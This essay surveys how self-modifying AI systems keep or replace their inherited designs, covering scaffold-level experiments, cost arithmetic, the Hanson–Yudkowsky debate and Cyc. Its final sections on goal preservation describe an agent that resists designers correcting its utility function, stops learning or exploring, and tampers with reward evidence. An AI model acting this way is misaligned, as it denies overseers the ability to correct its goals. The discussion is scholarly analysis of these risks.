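# Path dependence and retention of prior designs in self-improving AI systems

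## What it means for a self-modifying system to keep or abandon a design

A self-modifying AI system is one that can change its own code, its trained parameters, its goals or the procedure by which it makes such changes. Its successor is either the changed version or a new system that it helped to build. Every successor inherits program code, the products of earlier training, tools, files and some way of judging whether the next change is an improvement. Later versions keep part of this inheritance and drop the rest. People have long asked which parts last, and why, in technologies and organisms, but have only fairly recently asked this about AI.

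The idea of a machine that redesigns itself goes back at least to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could also design better machines. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classified self-modifying software by how deeply it changes itself. Some programs only disguise their code, while others tune themselves to a task but keep much the same underlying algorithm. He thought only recursive self-improvement, in which a system also gets better at improving itself, could repeatedly replace the original algorithm with a completely different one. He noted that if most of the source code changes from one generation to the next, it is unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He suggested thinking of such a system as trying to build a different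 system that achieves the same goals better. This assumes that the goals stay the same while the code changes, which is open to dispute.

Yampolskiy knew of no working example when he wrote. Limited ones now exist, but they change some of their parts and leave others alone, so "keeping a design" is too vague unless one specifies which part is kept.

### The layers that can change

The scaffold, which many researchers call the harness, is the ordinary program code, prompts and tools around a trained model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, also counts memory stores, skill libraries and stopping rules as part of it. Both people and the agent can read and edit all of this. The weights are the numbers in a neural network that are set during training. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares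 the weights to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop, where a sharper tool extends the reach of the hands but does not make them more dexterous.

A network's weights depend on its architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect) and its training procedure (the data, objective and algorithm used to train it). Weights work only in the architecture they were trained in, so changing the architecture normally means retraining the network, or at least converting the weights.

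Goals are harder to locate. In a present-day agent, part of the goal is a sentence in a prompt, part is a disposition that training left in the weights, and part is the score that outsiders apply to the result. The last layer is the method of improvement, the procedure for proposing, testing and selecting changes. It includes an acceptance rule, which determines whether a change is kept, undone or stored.

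Other writers divide the system into different layers. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, lists hardware first, then learning, code and goals. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists model, context, tools and architecture, but not goals. The layers also differ in how long changes to them last. Chen and colleagues point out that a revised answer vanishes when the task ends and a weight update made during use may last for a session, but changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely.

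*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one layer of a system changes while others stay. The program extends an earlier self-modifying coding agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine. It has a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that rewrites the program's code, including its own. At the start, the task agent makes a single call to a language model, and the meta agent has one tool for running commands and another for inspecting and editing files. Over many rounds of reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, the meta agent acquired a persistent memory and a way of tracking performance. The researchers then moved the program to grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, where it had to produce new task agents. When they carried over the two parts separately, nearly all of the benefit came from the old meta agent.

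So the program kept its method of improvement and replaced its way of solving tasks. The language model's weights also stayed the same, but that was because the researchers had frozen them. Whether this system "kept its design" therefore depends on which layer is being considered.

### Path dependence, lock-in and entrenchment

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on the order of earlier choices, and not only on which option is best now. For example, two identical agents might happen to store their first notes differently, one as text files and the other in a database. If each then writes tools that read its own format, the two may be equally capable a hundred versions later and still store their notes differently, only because of what each did first.

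Lock-in is path dependence so strong that no one is willing to spend the resources needed to leave the current design. If either agent could convert its notes in a minute, history would still explain the difference between them, but that agent would not be locked in. Economists made both ideas familiar in the 1980s, Paul David with the example of the QWERTY keyboard and W. Brian Arthur with a theory of competing technologies.

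Entrenchment is the resistance to change that a component acquires because other components depend on it. For example, the text-file format is entrenched once thirty tools read it. A component can be entrenched without path dependence, since other components would come to depend on some components, such as a function that opens files, whatever order the choices were made in.

Unlike these words, "retention" means only that a design has survived, and why it survived still needs to be explained.

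### Four reasons a part survives

A self-modifying system may keep a component because it is the best one available, because switching to a better one would take too much work, or because the search for changes never finds a better one. Someone outside the system may also forbid the change, as Zhang and colleagues did with the model's weights, the evaluation and, in their main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to modify next. In all four cases, the version history shows the same thing, with the component present at every step.

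The reasons a system might keep an old part differ in what would have to change for the system to replace it. Suppose researchers build an alternative, check it thoroughly and offer it to the system ready to use. If the system still declines it, the old part is the best, at least by the system's own acceptance rule. If the system accepts the alternative only when the researchers have done this work, the work of switching was the reason it kept the old part. If it would do the work itself as soon as someone pointed out the alternative, its search had missed that option. If it would switch but lacks permission, the explanation lies with whoever withholds permission. Today's experiments usually freeze the model, which makes it easy to mistake a frozen part for an entrenched one.

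Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues explain how a search can fail to reach some alternatives. They consider an agent that repeatedly revises its own work, with quality measured by a score that has a fixed maximum. The total gain over all rounds cannot exceed the distance from the starting score to the maximum, so the gain per round must shrink towards zero. The agent's score levels off while the set of changes it can reach stays the same, and the agent can escape this plateau only if that set grows. They hypothesize that the set can grow even while the weights stay frozen. In their example, an agent writes a script that isolates tests from one another, then reuses it in later rounds to check patches it could not check before.

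Running more copies of the same searcher does not obviously help. Three researchers ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 software repair tasks. At least one task was solved by none of the agents, and a majority of the agents failed on 23. The test was narrow, using one vendor's models in two strengths, but the result fits the idea that copies share blind spots. The larger hypothesis remains untested. The researchers propose an experiment to settle it, which would hold the model fixed and add capabilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they have not run it. In their records of 401 real development sessions, the amount of changed code falls from commit to commit. It also falls in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools, so the cause remains unclear.

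### A simple test for replacement

The cost explanation is the one that lends itself to arithmetic. The rule below is an illustration devised here, with invented numbers, and comes from no study. Replace a component when

gain per period × periods of use > building cost + revalidation cost + expected loss from forgotten functions.

Revalidation means checking that the replacement still does everything its predecessor did. The last term covers any job the old part did that the check misses because nobody wrote it down. A 10% chance of losing something worth 50, for example, is an expected loss of 5.

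Let the new part bring a gain of 2 per period for 20 periods, or 40 in all.

| Case | Building | Revalidation | Forgotten functions | Total cost | Total gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 8 | 5 | 43 | 40 | Old part stays |
| Building gets cheap | 3 | 8 | 5 | 16 | 40 | Old part goes |
| Checking then gets expensive | 3 | 35 | 5 | 43 | 40 | Old part stays |

A system that writes code with very little effort moves from the first row to the second. Whether it stays there depends on the effort of checking, which may not fall along with the effort of writing. At a total cost of 43, the replacement is worthwhile only if the system will use it for at least 22 periods, while at a total cost of 16, nine periods are enough. A system therefore has less reason to replace its current design if it expects to replace the new one soon.

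Chess engines show how large the checking term can get. Turchin, citing a chess programmer, reports that confirming a 1% improvement takes more than 10,000 games between the old version and the new, which takes a home computer about a day. A rough calculation suggests that 10,000 is a bare minimum. If the new engine wins 5,050 games and loses 4,950, it has 50 more wins than an even split would give, which is only one standard deviation for two equal engines. A lead of two standard deviations takes 40,000 games. The number of games needed also grows with the inverse square of the gain, so confirming an improvement half as large takes four times as many games. Small improvements to a mature component therefore take the most testing relative to their benefit.

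### The cost of leaving a design

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, Google DeepMind, October 2026) formally measures work as the number of operations a system must perform to reach a given result from a given starting state. A retained product of earlier effort, such as a table of solved chess endings, is useful because it reduces the work of later tasks, but replacing it also takes work.

A direct switch only installs the new component. A function-preserving switch also keeps every response that other tools rely on available within set limits on work. Sunehag defines the extra migration work as the work required for the function-preserving switch minus the work required for a baseline, which can be either the direct switch or keeping the old component. If later tasks rely on *T* separate responses and no shorter description of them exists, writing them into the replacement takes work proportional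 to *T*, while the direct switch takes a constant amount. This theorem formalizes entrenchment, since two designs that take the same work to adopt can later take vastly different amounts of work to replace.

If the store of old responses remains accessible after the switch, the system can use a small adapter (code that translates between interfaces) instead of copying the responses. A short program that regenerates the responses on demand can fail when each query has to finish quickly and cannot reuse results from the last one. Sunehag constructs such a case, in which no replacement shorter than about *T*/2 bits can answer every query in time.

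Replacing many parts at once also adds work. In his example, each worker in a group suits exactly one role. If *k* workers leave and *k* newcomers fill the empty roles in an unknown order, finding who belongs where can take *k*(*k* − 1)/2 trials. Replacing ten workers at once can therefore take 45 trials, while replacing them one after another takes none, because each newcomer has only one role to fill. This is a toy example, but it illustrates why engineers often prefer to change one thing at a time.

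Keeping a component also takes work. If it saves more work per period than its upkeep requires, it produces a net saving given enough periods. If its uses become steadily rarer, the total upkeep eventually exceeds the total savings. Sunehag gives the example of a part that saves one unit of work in periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After 1,024 periods it has saved 11 units, while an upkeep of just 0.05 units per period would have required about 51. He also compares maintaining a resource with letting it lapse and rebuilding it after a loss. Maintenance takes less work only when the work it requires per period is less than the probability of loss multiplied by the work of recovery. A system that can rebuild things easily therefore has less reason to maintain them.

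Sunehag's condition for replacement resembles the illustrative test, but it adds upkeep and counts the work of conversion and checking under migration. The main difference is that no function can be forgotten in his model, because the responses to preserve form a known, finite list. Real systems seldom have such a list and rely on tests. Sunehag gives the example of a program that looks up the tested answers, so it passes every test but fails on an input nobody tried. His results are proofs about constructed cases, so they establish what to count when deciding whether to replace a design and how those quantities can grow, but not how large they are in any existing AI system.

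### What systems change today

Most self-modification so far happens in the scaffold. An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer of 2024, a program that improves other programs and then receives its own code as input, while the language model stays unchanged. According to *Dalek* (2026), its average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. Researchers have since moved from optimizing prompts to optimizing workflows, scaffold code and, most recently, the code that does the optimizing. The definition of recursive self-design in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) does not require a system to rewrite its weights, as long as retained descendants can serve as the starting point for later rounds. A few systems change weights and scaffold together, including the one Luo, Huang and colleagues describe in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026).

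Self-modifying systems rarely rewrite their own standard of "better". Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. The gains from changing the scaffold are also uncertain. *Dalek* cites a comparison with equal feedback and computing budgets in which automatic evolution of the scaffold did not consistently beat spending more computation on each task. If the gain per period is that uncertain, keeping the old scaffold is often reasonable. Outsiders know only what the large laboratories publish about their own systems, and Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code does not show which parts of the old design survive.

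There are three competing views of what more capable systems would do with the designs they inherit. In the first, other parts come to depend on a component until replacing it takes more effort than it is worth, so a mature system consists largely of old parts. In the second, a capable enough system will replace any mechanism for which it can find a better one, and will keep only its goals. In the third, what survives depends mainly on the acceptance rule, regardless of the merits of the parts or the abilities of the system.

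## The case that accumulated components persist

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, has argued since at least 2008 that future minds will consist largely of what earlier minds and societies accumulated. He debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thought a single program might improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind within weeks. They argued on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared, and in person in 2011.

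### Content and architecture

Hanson (2008), in *Two Visions of Heritage*, wrote that people's inheritance includes the designs of cells and bodies, the design of the human mind, and the habits of the hunting, farming and industrial economies. He called most of this "content", meaning modular innovations that competition produces and that accumulate steadily within an architecture. Architectures also change, but less often, and he thought people alive now would be lucky to pass on one or two such changes.

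*Why Does Software Rot?* (2016) defines content as whatever one can add or change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture as everything else, with a spectrum between the two. In a word processor, a new spelling dictionary is content, while the way the program stores a document in memory is architecture, because nearly every feature relies on it. Architecture changes less than content almost by definition, since it is the part that is hard to change. The substantive claims are that most of a system's ability lies in its content and that content can survive a change of architecture.

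Hanson thought some old parts would be replaced. Older layers of the inheritance grow more slowly, so people shift to newer ones when they can, as they did when farming replaced hunting. He expected machines might replace brain tissue within a century, after which society would rely far less on biology but still heavily on the design of the mind and the methods of industry. Later, people could make AIs "by transferring mind content to new mind architectures". A self-modifying system that followed this pattern would occasionally change its architecture but keep most of its knowledge and skills.

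In Hanson's view, an AI system would inherit goals along with content, because content implicitly contains values as well as beliefs. He wrote that both should keep changing as more content accumulates. When Yudkowsky asked for an example, Hanson suggested that people who exist as software might be only mildly upset at dying if many recent copies of them were still alive. In a later post, *AI is Acceleration*, he expected AIs to inherit many human features and still change their priorities, as human descendants always have.

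He based the weight he gave to content mostly on the history of technology. *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) cites research on innovation, which finds that most value comes from many small improvements. He added that older AI researchers usually saw new architectures as rearrangements of old ones, and that most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He had conceded in 2008 that evolution is a poor designer and that much better architectures than the brain's probably exist, but he denied that this shows how quickly anyone could find them. An old architecture that is far from the best possible might then survive because the search for a better one is slow.

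Hanson contrasted his view with one he attributed to Yudkowsky, in which an AI reinvents nearly everything from its architecture and raw data. Yudkowsky rejected this summary of his position.

### Why gradual change carries old structure forward

In *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010), Hanson compared minds to cities. New York's layout dates largely from the age of horses and typewriters, and nobody understands in any depth why the city works so well. Hanson doubted that there is a brilliant theory of cities that a new city could follow, because a city works by getting many details right. Starting afresh might make each change cheaper, but the planners would have to be very sure which changes were good. He concluded that it is best to improve minds gradually, because their parts also depend on one another in intricate ways.

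The comparison with cities is weaker in one respect. A program can copy itself, redesign the copy and delete it if it fails, which nobody can do with New York, so a failed redesign does much less damage in software. But copying doesn't solve the problem of knowing which old functions to test for, which is the part Hanson stressed.

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, added a second mechanism. Many features of the world are stable arrangements that absorb small disturbances. If someone opens one more sandwich shop, another may soon close. Other things have more lasting effects. Innovations accumulate when they stay useful outside the setting they came from, and languages and laws last because people use them to coordinate. He also suggested that a complex world keeps adapting to whatever already fills it, so the more things of one kind there are, the more room there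 is for similar things later.

He applied this to brain emulations, or "ems", which engineers would make by scanning a particular human brain in detail and building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. An em would behave much like the person scanned, so it could take over that person's job in the same firm. Developers would later modify em brains, but they would mostly look for changes that make ems more productive in existing jobs and working relationships. For example, they would favor a change that makes an em 5% faster at its present job over one that would double its output if every firm reorganized around it. Minds and jobs could still change a great deal over time, but they would change together and in small steps.

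This is why Hanson expected more inheritance if ems come before other human-level machines. If conventional software replaced people directly, its costs and strengths might differ so much from theirs that it would be worth replacing whole social arrangements. Ems would make the change less abrupt. As developers learned to separate the parts of em brains, builders of conventional robots would have a reason to include similar parts, which would fit more easily into an economy of ems. Some of the human design could then survive even after conventional robots had displaced the ems.

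Hanson thought this order of events likely. He expected the technology for ems within roughly a century. Experienced AI researchers typically told him that their subfields had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years, and at that rate conventional AI would take 200 to 400 years to cover all of it. Conventional AI has since advanced far faster, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so his reasoning now suggests a sharper break with the past. However, the argument requires only that a new system fit the existing slots, and language models fit many of them. They work in human languages, use tools built for people and take on tasks from existing jobs.

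The pressure Hanson describes comes from users, colleagues and other software that rely on an AI working in a certain way. It applies much less to parts that nothing outside the system relies on, because the system can rewrite those without anyone else having to adjust.

### Entrenchment and rot

Hanson's *Entrenchit Happens* (2017) observes that mathematicians keep using the same few axioms out of an astronomical number of possible ones. The genetic code, legal systems and computer architectures show the same pattern, and he thinks these all persist because changing them is too much trouble. In *Opinion Entrenchment*, he says the way his university divides teaching into disciplines, classes and assignments once made sense but now mostly reflects inertia, because so much depends on it. He infers that familiar styles of software could dominate for a very long time.

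A reader of the 2017 post objected that axioms are a poor example. Mathematicians can often interpret one system of axioms inside another, so the old theorems carry over with little effort. Concepts and definitions are harder to replace because so much earlier work uses them. If this is right, axioms have the kind of simple adapter that can make switching easy, and their persistence needs another explanation.

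Hanson also argues, in *Why Does Software Rot?*, that a system which adapts to its circumstances tends to become more fragile, and harder to adapt again when they change. He sees this in brains, software, product designs, species and cells. As an architecture grows and takes on more content, it becomes harder to change. This does little harm while the problem stays the same, and the system can grow large and old. When a new environment calls for a different architecture, its developers mostly have to start over. He repeated this view in a 2025 podcast interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, saying of software systems that "in the end we usually just throw them away". He thinks refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) only delays this.

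Growing dependence on a part keeps it in place for a long time but eventually brings down the whole system, including that part. Long retention within one system is therefore weak evidence that anything will survive a restart, yet Hanson's account of heritage requires a great deal to survive restarts.

*Entrenchit Happens* offers a partial solution. Firms and products face rivals that can replace them, so a rotten one can fail without much loss to everyone else. A worldwide practice, such as a common computer architecture, has few or no rivals. Programs can therefore be replaced while the languages and file formats they share persist. In AI, people would discard individual agents quite often, while later agents would keep using the same programming languages and protocols. But Hanson gives no rule for predicting which systems will rot and which practices will last. Without one, the theory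 fits any outcome, because a part that survives counts as entrenched and a part that vanishes counts as lost to rot.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows what such a rule would need. Suppose the first adaptation of a new system costs *c*, the second 2*c*, the third 3*c* and so on, and that rebuilding the system costs *R* and resets the count. If developers rebuild after every *N* adaptations, the average cost per adaptation is

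*R*/*N* + *c*(*N* + 1)/2,

which is lowest when *N* is close to √(2*R*/*c*). With *R* = 200 and *c* = 1, the best time to rebuild is after 20 adaptations. If rebuilding becomes ten times cheaper, it is after about six. If patching becomes ten times cheaper as well, it is after 20 again. An AI that makes all programming cheaper would therefore not necessarily replace its systems sooner. That depends on whether it gets better at rebuilding faster than it gets better at patching. The quantity *c* measures rot, and if it were zero nobody would ever need to rebuild on account of age.

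### Lemire's reply

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire thinks good engineering can keep software from ageing. In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015), he pointed to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that Linus Torvalds first wrote for one type of personal computer. By 2015 it had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers, and it ran much of the internet and Android phones. Apache, then the most important web server, was also old and heavily patched. Lemire argued that both had become more flexible with age, and that start-ups were cheap to launch because they could build on such programs.

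Lemire attributed this mainly to modularity. If a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in the sound driver, so programmers may have to search only a few thousand lines of code instead of millions. Abstraction also helps, because the program that plays a song does not need to know how the sound chip works. Programmers also have test suites and version control. Where software becomes crippling to work on, Lemire blamed technical debt, which builds up when programmers adapt a program in a hurry without proper tests, documentation or design, and young programs can have plenty of it too. He acknowledged that a mistake at one level of abstraction can cause errors in the levels above, which may limit how many levels programmers can add.

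Lemire also proposed a test. If updates damage software, its "age" should be measurable, and a heavily modified program like the Linux kernel should decline faster than one that people rarely touch. He believed the opposite is true and concluded that older AIs should be better than younger ones at most things. However, he gave examples but no measurements, and his examples are programs that lasted. A fair test would also have to include abandoned programs.

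Hanson answered that systems like Linux grow old and large because their core architecture does not change. He cited the database company Oracle, whose product some firms were replacing with newer ones. Lemire had already written that Oracle's database had not become worse, but that Oracle had designed it before anyone ran such software on thousands of servers in a cloud. Some customers would leave under either explanation, but only Hanson's implies that the old patches made the database harder to adapt, and neither man showed whether they did. The histories of large software rewrites are more direct evidence on this question than their examples.

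Even if Lemire is right, old components may not persist. Ben Babcock, a reader of Lemire's blog, suggested that a long-lived AI would become a Ship of Theseus, with all of its original code eventually replaced. Lemire's own examples also involve replacement. In the Linux kernel, new drivers replace old ones, and after Lemire learned a better way to check whether a number is divisible by seven while teaching his son, he could barely remember his old method. Modular design makes individual parts easier to replace, but it tends to preserve the interfaces between them, such as the agreed way in which a driver and a kernel exchange data, because the modules on both sides rely on them.

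### Cyc as a test case

Hanson's example of accumulated content was Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb. According to Hanson's *I Heart Cyc* (2008), Lenat concluded from Eurisko that researchers overrated architecture and that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He thought people would have to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and ask questions. He also thought his colleagues had been too comfortable starting every project from scratch.

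Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993 that Cyc's implementation was there only to help content accumulate, and that they rebuilt or refined it when it could not handle some new assertion. The content was therefore supposed to outlast the software, much as Hanson's general view would suggest.

Hanson predicted that if knowing a lot is anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, other serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own representations, since no other source matched its size and integration. Yudkowsky replied that there was almost no knowledge in it to import. He proposed replacing every English name in the database with a random label and seeing what the program could still do. A chess program would play just as well, he argued, but Cyc would be left with little more than some counting and simple logic. Hanson objected that the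 same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it could not be a good test of knowledge.

The imports did not happen, and AI researchers outside Cyc's own company made little use of it. OpenCyc, a public subset of the database, eventually shut down. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might still have too little content, or that Lenat had sought "the wrong content or format".

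Cyc's failure counts against the idea that content moves easily between architectures. It does not show that knowledge is unimportant, since the language models that later did what Cyc was meant to do contain an enormous amount of it. Cyc's entries were modular in that its staff could add one without disturbing the others, but they were useful mainly to a program that reasoned in Cyc's own formal language. Anyone else had to translate them, and learning from ordinary text turned out to be the better option. If Lenat's format was wrong, then the content's usefulness depended on the format. Cyc's makers kept its content for decades, and the rest of the field then started over without it, which fits Hanson's account of rot better than his account of heritage.

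### Inheritance through human text

Language models support Hanson's argument better. Developers train them on a large share of what people have written, so they acquire facts, techniques and habits of argument that took humans centuries to accumulate. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* Hanson says advanced AIs are "now inheriting pretty much everything about our culture" that they can inherit. Gökce Sahin's essay on language models and cultural evolution similarly describes them as accessible repositories of information that could help people build new knowledge, though the models do not yet innovate as much as people do.

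Arbitrary conventions are one sign of inheritance. A machine that worked everything out from raw observations might rediscover arithmetic, but nothing would lead it to English spelling or the names of the months. Language models reproduce both, and can only have got them from people. A correct theorem in a model's output, however, could in principle be either inherited or derived independently.

Content carries over by a different route from the one Hanson had in mind in 2008. When developers train a new model from scratch, it learns again from text rather than receiving the old model's content translated into a new representation. Almost any architecture that can process language can use the text, a compatibility that Cyc's database lacked. But the part that persists is a body of writing stored outside the model, which can outlast all the weights trained on it.

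Developers also chose to train models on human text because it is plentiful and it works, so its use in today's systems does not show that an AI would keep it if it could choose. Stronger evidence for Hanson would be a system that could learn the same skills from its own experiments at a reasonable cost but kept using the human material anyway.

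## The case that a capable system replaces its mechanisms and keeps its goals

Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the 2008 debate, thought a capable enough AI would keep an inherited mechanism only until it found a better one, but that its goals would become permanent at some point. His argument for replacing mechanisms compares evolution with engineering, while the argument for keeping goals is about how an agent makes choices. The two arguments are harder to combine than they first seem.

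### Changing many parts at once

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that evolution easily accumulates a thousand separate small improvements but almost never finds two changes that help together and do harm separately, while human designers routinely plan such combinations. He concluded that evolution never refactors its code, and that some old structures in organisms survive only because evolution cannot change everything that depends on them in one step. A designer could do this in the earlier example by rewriting the text-file format and all thirty tools that read it together.

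Yudkowsky used "seed AI" to mean an AI designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. He expected it to start by improving small components rather than making sweeping redesigns, because a weak AI understands only small parts of any complicated system, including itself. Its programmers would give it clear performance measures for these early improvements.

He described four stages of understanding, each of which lets the AI change more of itself. At the first, it rewrites code without changing the algorithm, as an optimizing compiler does. At the second, it knows what a piece of code is for, so it can replace one way of storing a list with another that serves the same purpose. At the third, it can invent new algorithms and test them against simple internal measures, such as how quickly it retrieves a useful concept. At the fourth, it can connect a general theory of intelligence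 to observations of its own thinking, and those observations to its source code, so it can design a new mental process and fit it into the whole.

In 2002 he thought even the second stage was beyond existing AI. Language models now make that kind of change routinely. The Hyperagents program rewrote its own method of improvement, which is some of what he placed at the third stage, but it did so only in its scaffold. No published system understands its own weights well enough to redesign them part by part, so the highest stage is still hypothetical.

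Yudkowsky also contrasted the growth of human culture with that of a seed AI. Human culture grows quickly because each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire, but the brains doing the work have hardly changed. When a seed AI improves one of its components, it may become a better designer and find a way to improve the same component again. Components would then be replaced sooner than in Hanson's account. However, this works only if each round of improvements reveals enough new ones to sustain the next round. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew how capable an AI would have to be to keep this going, and he warned against relying on an unintelligent program to start the process.

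One of his warnings fits the opposite view rather well. He expected AI designers to tidy up the human design, but advised them to do it anxiously in case they left out something important. His example was the part of the brain that recognizes faces. Some evidence suggests that it also helps people acquire fine visual expertise in general, so designers who dropped it as a human peculiarity might lose that broader function without realizing it.

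A seed AI that redesigns itself runs the same risk. Yudkowsky thought its makers could give it something like a sense organ for code. Human programmers lack one, and he compared them to blind painters. If such a sense made replacements easier to check as well as to write, far fewer old parts would be worth keeping. If it helped only with the writing, many would still be worth keeping because of the effort needed to check their replacements.

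### What Yudkowsky claimed in the debate

Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's views described an AI that reinvents nearly everything. Yudkowsky wrote that the summary did not represent his views "even poorly". On 11 December 2008, two days after the summary appeared, he published *What I Think, If Not Why*, which lists his positions and deliberately omits the arguments for them.

According to this list, a well-designed mind would need some data, but much less than a person does. It would learn from a small group of programmers and later from a large stock of electronic data, so human knowledge would be one of its inputs, though it would not have to keep that knowledge in its original form. He also wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights, whereas Hanson gave most of the credit to accumulated content.

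He thought an AI would at some point become able to improve itself strongly and sustainably, no later than when it could write its own textbooks on AI theory. After that, it could "swallow and improve its entire design chain". He did not define the phrase, but the highest stage he described in 2002 suggests that he meant everything from the theory of intelligence down to the running code. He did not insist on the speed that Hanson found so implausible, and wrote that his argument would still hold if the process took two years.

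Yudkowsky thought an AI could get well past human ability just by correcting the visible flaws in human thinking. He argued that scientists spend so little of their time on key insights that removing the waste would make the thinking at least a thousand times faster. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Neither had measurements. They disagreed about whether a search finds better designs, and knowing the flaws of the old design does not settle that question.

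Yudkowsky predicted what he called the default case, in which researchers with shallow insights build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes are improvements on balance, but some may alter its values. Eventually it gets smart enough to guarantee that further changes preserve its values, and from then on they stay fixed forever. The AI keeps the goals it has at that point, which may differ from the ones its makers gave it.

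Two AIs that started with the same goals could make the same early improvements in a different order, drift differently and end up with different permanent goals, which would be path dependence followed by lock-in. Their mechanisms could still converge if both kept searching until they found the best design. Yudkowsky contrasted this drift in goals with the case he wanted, in which the AI never makes a change that might alter its values. A guarantee of this would have to hold through a billion successive modifications. It would cover the criterion the AI uses to choose actions, not the effects of those actions on the world.

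### Why a new goal differs from a new mechanism

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would have a drive to preserve its goals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012. An agent can judge a new mechanism by whether it would help achieve the agent's goals. If it judges a new goal in the same way, the standard is its present goals, and a successor with different goals will usually do worse by that standard.

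An agent that wants to cure malaria could replace its planning program, its memory and the model it runs on, and count the result as an improvement because it expects more cures. If it changed its goal to proving theorems, it would expect fewer cures. Its successor would be content with the new goal, but the current agent has to decide whether to make the change, and it does so using its current goal.

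Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to people. When Hanson said that values would keep changing as heritage accumulates, Yudkowsky replied that if very few agents in the future share your values, that future should, on the face of it, contain little that you value.

An agent may sometimes best achieve its present goals by changing them, for example if other parties can inspect its goals and will cooperate only if it wants something different. More importantly, the argument assumes that the agent has a definite goal and consults it when evaluating changes to itself. No single part of a present-day agent serves as that goal.

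### Three agents and an offer

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument and finds conditions under which it fails. At each time step in the model, the agent chooses an action in the world and can also change its policy or utility function for the next step. The policy is the complete rule that determines the agent's actions from everything that has happened so far. The utility function gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and later scores count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay.

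They define three agents, which differ in how they evaluate the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores future events with the utility function that it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores them with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts the actions that its modified self would really take.

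Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. The following numbers are invented to show how each agent would respond. Suppose it plays one game per step, wins 60% of them, scores 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The discount weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so its expected discounted score is 0.6 × 10 = 6. With the new utility function, its successor would have no reason to prefer one move over another and might win only 5% of its games.

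The realistic agent values the present game at 0.6 and all later ones at 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, for a total of 1.05, so it refuses. The hedonistic agent expects the maximum score at every step, worth 10, so it accepts. The ignorant agent sees no difference and might make the change by accident. The table adds a second offer, a better search program that raises the win rate to 70% without changing the utility function.

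| Offer | Hedonistic agent | Ignorant agent | Realistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Utility function that always gives 1 | 10 | 6 | 1.05 |
| Better search program, same goal | 6 | 6 | 6.9 |

Only the realistic agent both rejects the empty goal and recognizes the value of the better mechanism. The other two predict their future moves as if the old policy would still choose them, so they cannot tell that a better program would win more games. An agent must therefore understand what its modifications do to choose them well.

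Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that choose arbitrarily between equally good options, and it allows the agent's code to change. A rewrite that saves computing time but leads to essentially the same behavior is harmless, which Everitt and colleagues give as one reason not to punish every self-modification.

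The theorem makes strong assumptions: the agent always takes the best action by its own beliefs, it knows exactly what each modification would do, and neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on which modifications it has made. The result also covers only the situations the agent actually reaches. It does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports a win after every game, because this changes the evidence the agent receives without changing its utility function.

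Preserving a goal is useful only if the goal is right. The paper points out that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers meant the agent to learn its goals gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning, because the later goals look worse by the standard of its current ones. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers its expected utility. A realistic agent could therefore retain a provisional goal long after its designers intended to replace it.

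### The gap between the two halves

The model supports the claim about goals but gives the agent no reason to replace its mechanisms. In the model, thinking takes no time and the initial policy is already the best possible, so no other search program could improve on the agent's own. The third row of the table requires a limited agent, which the theorem does not cover. Yudkowsky's seed AI is also limited, since otherwise it would have nothing to improve.

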